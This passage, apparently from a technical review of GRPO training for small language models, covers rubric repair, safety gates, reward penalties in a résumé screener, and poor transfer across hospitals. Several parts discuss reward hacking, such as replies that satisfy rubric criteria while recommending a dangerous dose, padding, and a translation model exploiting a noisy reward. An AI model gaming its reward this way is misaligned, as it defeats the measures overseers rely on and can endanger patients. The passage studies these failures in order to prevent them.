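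For the man with chest pain, an attacker could write a reply that meets the hospital's three criteria but recommends a dangerous dose of another drug. Adding a criterion about doses would fix this flaw before the policy learned to write such replies.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Accuracy averaged 77.1% over nine test sets with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the originals. It was only 71.7% when a model was asked to describe possible flaws without writing a flawed answer. Repair also made weak judges more accurate. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, accuracy on one set of benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 71.5%, perhaps because the revised criteria include the facts needed to apply them.

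The team then used GRPO to train three small Qwen models on 2,000 general user requests and tested them on the hardest HealthBench conversations:

| Policy | Untrained | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

The models improved on all five qualities in this test, including communication. That is encouraging because padding usually makes communication worse. But the results cover only the finished models, so they cannot show whether repair prevents scores from peaking and then falling. The attacker may also miss flaws that a policy finds after thousands of attempts.

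Online rubric elicitation, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2025, responds to such flaws during training. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, it compares the policy's answers with reference answers and derives new criteria from the differences. It can therefore target a fault that has only just appeared. However, it needs continued access to a model that can write good criteria, and the fault may earn rewards until a comparison reveals it.

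### Gates for safety

Better rubrics still allow a strong score on one quality to offset a failure on another. A gate rules this out for chosen requirements. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, used one to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes a counsellor's next reply. The model first states its understanding of the client and a plan, and the reward is

$$r = g\,Q\,\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\min(c_{\text{plan}},\, c_{\text{reply}})\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

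The gate $g$ is 1 if a judge finds the reply safe and 0 otherwise, and $Q$ measures the reply's quality, mainly by its similarity to the real counsellor's reply. The other two scores measure whether the plan fits the client and whether the reply carries it out. With $Q = 0.6$, a plan score of 1 and a reply score of 0.3, the reward is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39. Averaging the plan and reply scores would raise the reward to 0.50, because a good plan would partly make up for a reply that ignores it.

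An unsafe reply gets zero, the lowest possible reward, so it can never score above its group's mean and so can never receive a positive advantage. By contrast, methods that weight each objective by its room for improvement, such as IdealPO, can make a harmful but creative reply more likely.

When Zheng and colleagues added the two consistency scores, the share of outputs in which the client's situation, the plan and the reply did not fit together fell from 43% to 12%. Clinical raters also preferred the result. The effect of the gate is unknown because every reinforcement-learning run used it, and a separate judge already passed 99.65% of replies as safe after SFT, compared with 99.76% at the end.

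In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer test. They used their method, T²-GRPO, to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to talk to a simulated dementia patient. T²-GRPO applies the gate after normalisation, so a conversation with a safety violation gets a fixed advantage of $-\lambda$, however well it did otherwise. Violations include giving the patient permission to do something unsafe and using coercion that makes the patient more agitated.

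The method also assigns credit to individual messages without a critic or extra judging. The simulator labels the patient's behaviour after every message, and fixed rules convert the labels into levels of distress and resistance from 0 to 3. A message earns a reward when either level falls. Within each group, the method replaces each reward with its rank, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If one of eight messages reduces distress and the others change nothing, standard normalisation gives the seven tied messages −0.38 and the best one 2.65, while ranking gives them −0.14 and 1. With finely graded scores, though, ranking would enlarge the gaps between nearly tied messages, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does.

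Claude Opus 4.7 graded the trained models on 200 new scenarios:

| Training | Safety violations | Quality of care (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the gate | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| GDPO with ranking and message rewards | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| T²-GRPO, all three additions | 2.1% | 0.82 |

The gate reduced violations by more than half in both comparisons. It slightly lowered the quality of care when used alone, but not when the policy also received rewards for each message.

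The paper states that every conversation with a violation gets a lower advantage than every safe one. This is true only if $\lambda$ is greater than 5, because a safe conversation's advantage is the sum of five ranks between −1 and 1 and can be as low as −5.

### When too few answers pass

Strict requirements leave a weak policy with little to learn from. Suppose a dimension has five criteria and a small model meets each one 60% of the time, independently. An answer has a 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, chance of meeting all five, so in 52% of groups of eight no answer does. With ten criteria, the figure is 95%. If the reward has no other part, such groups tie and produce no update. When ProRubric merged all the criteria into one dimension, about two thirds of groups tied, and coverage was 33.5 instead of 35.0.

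Applying the gate after normalisation does not solve this problem. If every answer in a group violates the safety rule, all of them receive $-\lambda$ and training makes each one less likely. But when the policy always fails on a prompt, these updates average to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient. The policy must produce some safe answers before it can learn from the gate.

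It makes sense to add the gate only after SFT has trained the model to pass often. Partial credit suits the remaining criteria, since it did as well as strict credit in the ProRubric experiments. For the man with chest pain, the hospital could gate the reward on asking about allergies before recommending aspirin, and give partial credit for tone and explanation.

The remedies also rest on different assumptions. Some reduce credit that an answer has not earned, while others deal with criteria that the rubric lacks:

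| Remedy | Assumption | Unearned credit | Missing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | The criteria in a dimension belong together | Reduces the reward for bare mentions | Failure clauses add some |
| Rubric Dropout | A good answer scores well on most subsets of the rubric | Makes single tricks less reliable | No effect |
| FRDA | Every dimension deserves equal weight | No direct effect | No effect, but it protects qualities with few criteria |
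| Preference score added to FRDA | A general reward model judges the field well | No direct effect | Adds qualities that people value |
| RubricArmor | A model can anticipate the policy's tricks | Clearer criteria help the judge | Adds them before training |
| Online rubric elicitation | The reference answers are better than the policy's | No direct effect | Adds them during training |
| Safety gate | The judge recognises violations | No effect | No effect, but other scores cannot offset a failure |

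Of these remedies, only Rubric Dropout and FRDA have been compared in the same experiment. RubricArmor changes the rubric before training and the first three change how training uses it, so an institution could combine them. Language models graded all the open-ended answers in the tests of ProRubric, Rubric Dropout, FRDA and RubricArmor, so it is unclear whether clinicians would see the same improvements.

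## Harsh penalties, poor transfer and the limits of small models

Training can go wrong even when a program computes the reward directly from correct labels, leaving no judge to exploit. In hiring, the size of the penalties caused the problem.

### Penalties in a hiring model

Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to screen job applicants. The model reads a résumé and a job description, then gives a numerical score and a verdict, selected or rejected. The team generated about 3,000 examples from templates and logical rules. They trained the model with SFT and then ran GRPO on the same examples, with a hand-written reward in four parts:

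| Part | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.4 | +2 for selecting a qualified candidate, 0 for rejecting an unqualified one, −1 for selecting an unqualified one, −2 for rejecting a qualified one |
| Numerical score | 0.2 | +1 if it matches the expected score, 0 if it is consistent with it, −1 if it is invalid or illogical |
| Skills | 0.2 | +1 for a match of at least 75%, 0 for 40–74%, −1 for less or for no data |
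| Experience | 0.2 | +1 if score and verdict fit the candidate's level, 0 if they fit partly, −1 if they do not |

In early runs, heavier penalties made training unstable and the model too ready to reject. Jain and colleagues do not give the earlier penalties, but simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let $c_{\text{select}}$ be the reward lost by selecting an unqualified candidate, and $c_{\text{reject}}$ the reward lost by rejecting a qualified one. A model that thinks a candidate is qualified with probability $q$ earns more on average by selecting if

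$$q > \frac{c_{\text{select}}}{c_{\text{select}} + c_{\text{reject}}}.$$

In the verdict part of the final reward, the loss is 0.4 for selecting an unqualified candidate and 1.6 for rejecting a qualified one, so the model does best to select anyone with more than a 20% chance of being qualified. If the penalty for selecting an unqualified candidate were 10 points instead of 1, that threshold would be 4/(4 + 1.6), or 71%. A small model rarely reaches that level of confidence, so it would reject most candidates even though the reward applied every label correctly.

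Besides softening the penalties, Jain and colleagues limited how far GRPO could move the model. They used a learning rate of 0.000002, a hundredth of the rate for SFT, and a KL weight of 0.1, and they stopped after one pass of 337 steps. They changed these settings together with the reward, so it is unclear which changes mattered.

On 104 new résumés, accuracy rose from 89.4% after SFT to 91.4% after GRPO. The published accuracy, recall and F1 scores imply these counts:

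| | SFT | SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 52 | 52 |
| Qualified, rejected | 9 | 9 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 41 | 43 |
| Unqualified, selected | 2 | 0 |

The whole gain amounts to two résumés. If training had flipped two verdicts at random, both would have changed in the same direction half the time. The same rules produced the training and test examples, so the test does not measure whether a recruiter would agree with the model. Jain and colleagues also cite a 97% fall in the training loss, but the advantages in a group sum to zero, so GRPO's loss mainly tracks the KL penalty.

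The reward punished rejecting a qualified candidate most heavily, yet the model still rejected nine of 61 (15%). GRPO's normalisation may explain this. All the answers in a group concern the same candidate. If the candidate is qualified, the verdict part of the reward is 0.8 for a correct answer and −0.8 for a wrong one, a gap of 1.6. If not, it is 0 or −0.4, a gap of 0.4. When the other parts of the reward are equal across the group, dividing by the standard deviation removes this fourfold difference. The probability of being qualified above which the model should select a candidate then rises from 20% to about 50%. Omitting the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would keep this threshold at 20%. Including more qualified candidates in the training set would also lower it.

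### X-rays from other hospitals

In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain its reasoning about a chest X-ray and then list the findings. They started from MedGemma-4B, Google's small medical model for text and images, and used training images from MIMIC, a public collection. They gave Gemini 2.5 the correct labels for 2,000 images and instructed it to write the reasoning as if working them out. Radiologists reviewed a sample of 100. After SFT on these examples, the team ran GRPO on 1,000 other images, with four answers per image. Both stages fitted on one high-end graphics card.

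They tried two rewards. The simpler one compares the set of findings the model lists, $\hat Y$, with the correct set, $Y$:

$$J = \frac{|Y \cap \hat Y|}{|Y \cup \hat Y|}.$$

If the X-ray shows pneumonia and fluid around the lung, and the model lists fluid and a fracture, the reward is 1/3. Answers in the wrong format get zero, and very short ones lose part of their reward.

The second reward gives 100 points for an exact match and partial credit for individual findings. It deducts points for false findings, duplicates and labels outside the official list, and for giving one label in more than 70% of recent predictions. On validation images, the best models scored about the same with this detailed reward (0.257) as with the simple one (0.258), compared with 0.253 after SFT.

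These scores are macro-F1, which balances missed findings against false ones and gives rare and common findings equal weight. The final tests used 518 images from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection, and 488 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH test covers only nine of CheXpert's 14 labels, so the middle column shows the CheXpert score for those nine. NV-Reason is a similar model from NVIDIA, trained with about 50 times as much data.

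| Model | CheXpert, 14 labels | CheXpert, 9 shared labels | NIH, 9 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, untrained | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| After SFT | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |
| NV-Reason | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.297 |

GRPO raised the CheXpert score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%. Neither hospital supplied the training images, which came from MIMIC. MIMIC defines its labels in the same way as CheXpert, while NIH uses a different method. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model learned CheXpert's labelling conventions from the reward, whereas it had learned links between images and diseases that hold under any convention from Gemini's explanations. Because NV-Reason also scored far lower on NIH images than on CheXpert, they attribute the drop to reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks rather than to their own small budget.

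The recalculated column weakens part of this account. On the nine shared labels, GRPO raised the CheXpert score by only 0.01. About 90% of the reported gain came from labels that the NIH test leaves out, especially "lung opacity", which rose from 0.161 to 0.743. The untrained model had already scored 0.748 on that label, so GRPO mostly recovered performance lost during SFT. NV-Reason's steep drop is also less serious than it looks, because its NIH score still matched the best small model's.

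The model did worse on NIH images, with scores falling for seven of the nine findings, although this is one training run and the scores for rare findings depend on few images. On average, the full pipeline also left the model no better than untrained MedGemma in either test. A hospital that compared only the last two stages on CheXpert would have seen a clear improvement.

*StatLLaMA* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between subjects. The GRPO settings that gave a statistics model its best score on a statistics exam also substantially lowered its school mathematics score, even though the training data included such problems. The team abandoned GRPO for DPO.

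Training does not always narrow a model in this way. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from one medical exam, with no answer key. A medical reward model scored every step of the reasoning, and the lowest step score became the reward. Accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.3% on a separate diagnostic dataset and from 55.0% to 56.1% on another exam. Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer transferred less well. Rewards for reasoning may therefore transfer better than rewards for labels, but the paper did not test the kind of label reward used for the X-rays.

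### When no sampled answer is good

GRPO learns only from answers that the policy samples. If the policy gives a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a good answer, and the policy would have to sample 693 answers to have an even chance of producing one.

When every answer in a group fails, a graded rubric can still rank them, but GRPO then makes the least bad one more likely. If none of eight replies to the man with chest pain asks about allergies, the highest-ranked reply may be clearer than the others but just as unsafe. SFT can teach the missing question from a single example because the example comes from outside the policy.

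Training also adds little if the policy already gives its best answer most of the time. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that operates simple web pages. After SFT, it completed 49.1% of 55 test episodes. None of 18 GRPO runs with different settings clearly improved on this. Raising the learning rate to 0.00001 lowered the success rate to 33.3%, and doubling that learning rate lowered success to zero. An 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

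The same procedure worked on other tasks. Gan and colleagues picked tasks on which the model succeeded more often when it sampled its words at random than when it always chose the most likely one. GRPO raised the success rate on these tasks by up to 22 points. The model could already produce a better answer than its first choice, and GRPO could make that answer the first choice. Some of the rise may be regression to the mean, since the selection favoured tasks with poor first choices.

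An institution can measure this gap before paying for any training. If the gap is small, the gain from training is likely to be small too. *Everything in Moderation* (Xu and Zheng, 2026) found that a short reinforcement-learning stage after SFT raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 64.1% to 65.3%, an increase smaller than the typical variation between runs.

### A stronger start and easier questions first

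Tattersall (2026) examined these limits in a simple setting in *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles. Tattersall trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply two- to five-digit numbers without a calculator. Each run lasted 24 hours on one graphics card, with eight answers per problem and a right-or-wrong reward.

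In the standard GRPO run, 58.7% of the problems produced tied groups. These were mainly hard problems early in training and easy ones later. More than halfway through training, accuracy on the three hardest kinds of problem crashed to zero before recovering.

Tattersall traces the crash to the KL penalty. Every advantage in a tied group is zero, but the penalty still applies and pulls the policy back towards the untrained model. Setting the penalty to zero for tied groups prevented the crash and gave much better results. Another run used DAPO's changes instead, including its rule of discarding tied groups. The last run kept the penalty fix and chose problems adaptively. The table shows accuracy on 100 test problems of each kind; no training problem had a six-digit number.

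| Digits | Untrained | Standard GRPO | No penalty on ties | DAPO's changes | No penalty on ties, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 30% | 91% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 0% | 72% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| 5 × 5 | 0% | 24% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 6 × 3 | 1% | 64% | 78% | 66% | 80% |

The penalty fix may have worked simply because it weakened the penalty overall. Removing the penalty from more than half of the problems cuts its average strength by more than half, so a lower penalty on every problem might have worked as well. The thesis includes no test of this, and each column comes from a single run. DAPO's changes may have worked poorly on the small model because so many groups tied early in training that updates became rare.

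The adaptive method favours problems that the model gets right about half the time. If $n$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the problem's value for training is

$$\rho(n) = 1 - \left|\frac{2n}{G} - 1\right|,$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a tie. The program keeps a running average of this value for each of the 16 combinations of digits, and draws problems from each combination roughly in proportion to it. Every combination keeps at least a 2% share, so that the model still meets problems it cannot yet solve. The most useful problems moved from two digits in the first 500 steps to five digits by step 8,000. The method's benefit over the penalty fix alone is uncertain, since nine points on 100 problems could be chance. A hospital could apply the same idea to its question categories, using the spread of rubric scores in place of the even split.

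Tattersall skipped SFT because the model could already solve the easy problems, but recommends SFT for any model that rarely answers correctly. Chess results in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) support this advice. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO alone stayed at zero accuracy and never learned the answer format, but the same model learned steadily after SFT. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) found that, in models with 70 to 500 million parameters, PPO brought little or no gain if perplexity after SFT was above roughly 20, which is equivalent to choosing each token from 20 equally likely options.

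Leaving out the hardest problems can also help. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, trained Qwen models on competition mathematics, with either all five difficulty levels or only the three easiest:

| Model size | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5B | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3B | about 47% | about 47% |

Training on the easier set took only about 45% as many steps as training on the full set. The 1.5B model trained this way solved 14.9% of level 5 problems, the hardest, against 12.5% with the full set, although it had never practised problems at that level. A random sample of the same size from all levels gave worse results than the full set, so the benefit did not come from shorter training.

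Yadav and colleagues interpret this as a capacity boundary, a size below which a model cannot represent the reasoning that hard problems require. Their results fit that view, but they would look the same if the models could learn the reasoning and never sampled it. In Tattersall's runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0% to 69% on five-digit multiplication, so a score of zero before training does not prove that a model is too small.

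A finer reward can reduce ties too. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the investment company Vanguard trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 examples and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. When the reward combined this rubric with a graded measure of the search results, rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a right-or-wrong reward. The share of searches that found an answer in the top three results rose by up to 6%.

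The small model's weakness caused only some of those ties. Under the right-or-wrong reward, 18% of groups were ones in which every rewrite failed. If that figure and the total share of ties describe the same training, every rewrite succeeded in about 75% of groups, and harder queries would have helped more than easier ones. The test used general-knowledge questions, so it does not show how the rubric performs on financial documents.

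### One reward at several model sizes

Fan and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen3 on four medical tests, using the same reward for reasoning steps. They compared training each model with leaving it untrained and using the reward model to choose among 16 answers it wrote to each question. The table shows average accuracy. The middle column gives the result for the better of two selection methods. For the trained models, the final answer is the most common of 16.

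| Model size | Trained on its majority answers | Untrained, reward model selects | Trained on reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 56.1% | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| 4B | 65.2% | 68.5% | 73.4% |
| 8B | 72.4% | 72.5% | 76.7% |

Training on reasoning steps clearly beat selection at 4 and 8 billion parameters, but selection scored higher on three of the four tests at 1.7 billion. Fan and colleagues explain that selection needs only one good answer among the 16, whereas training has to make good answers typical. Selection's lead at 1.7 billion is uncertain because all its scores are whole percentages, as would happen if the team used only 100 questions per test or rounded the results. All the training used the test questions, without their answers, so the table shows how well a model adapts to a known set of questions.

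The smallest models also gained least in psychiatry, where ClinMPO gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model only four more correct answers. They may also need more answers per group during training. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned more mathematics with 16 answers per group than with four, while 4- and 7-billion-parameter models benefited little from the increase.

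A smaller model can gain more than a larger one. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) trained translation models with 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters on the same reward. The larger one improved more in seven of 13 languages and the smaller one in five. In Yoruba, the larger model's score for preserving meaning fell slightly, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. It suggests that a smaller model has less capacity to exploit a noisy reward.

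Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital with a 1.7-billion-parameter model would do better to select among the model's answers than to train it. But selection requires generating 16 answers to every question and scoring them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which removes much of the saving that made the small model attractive.
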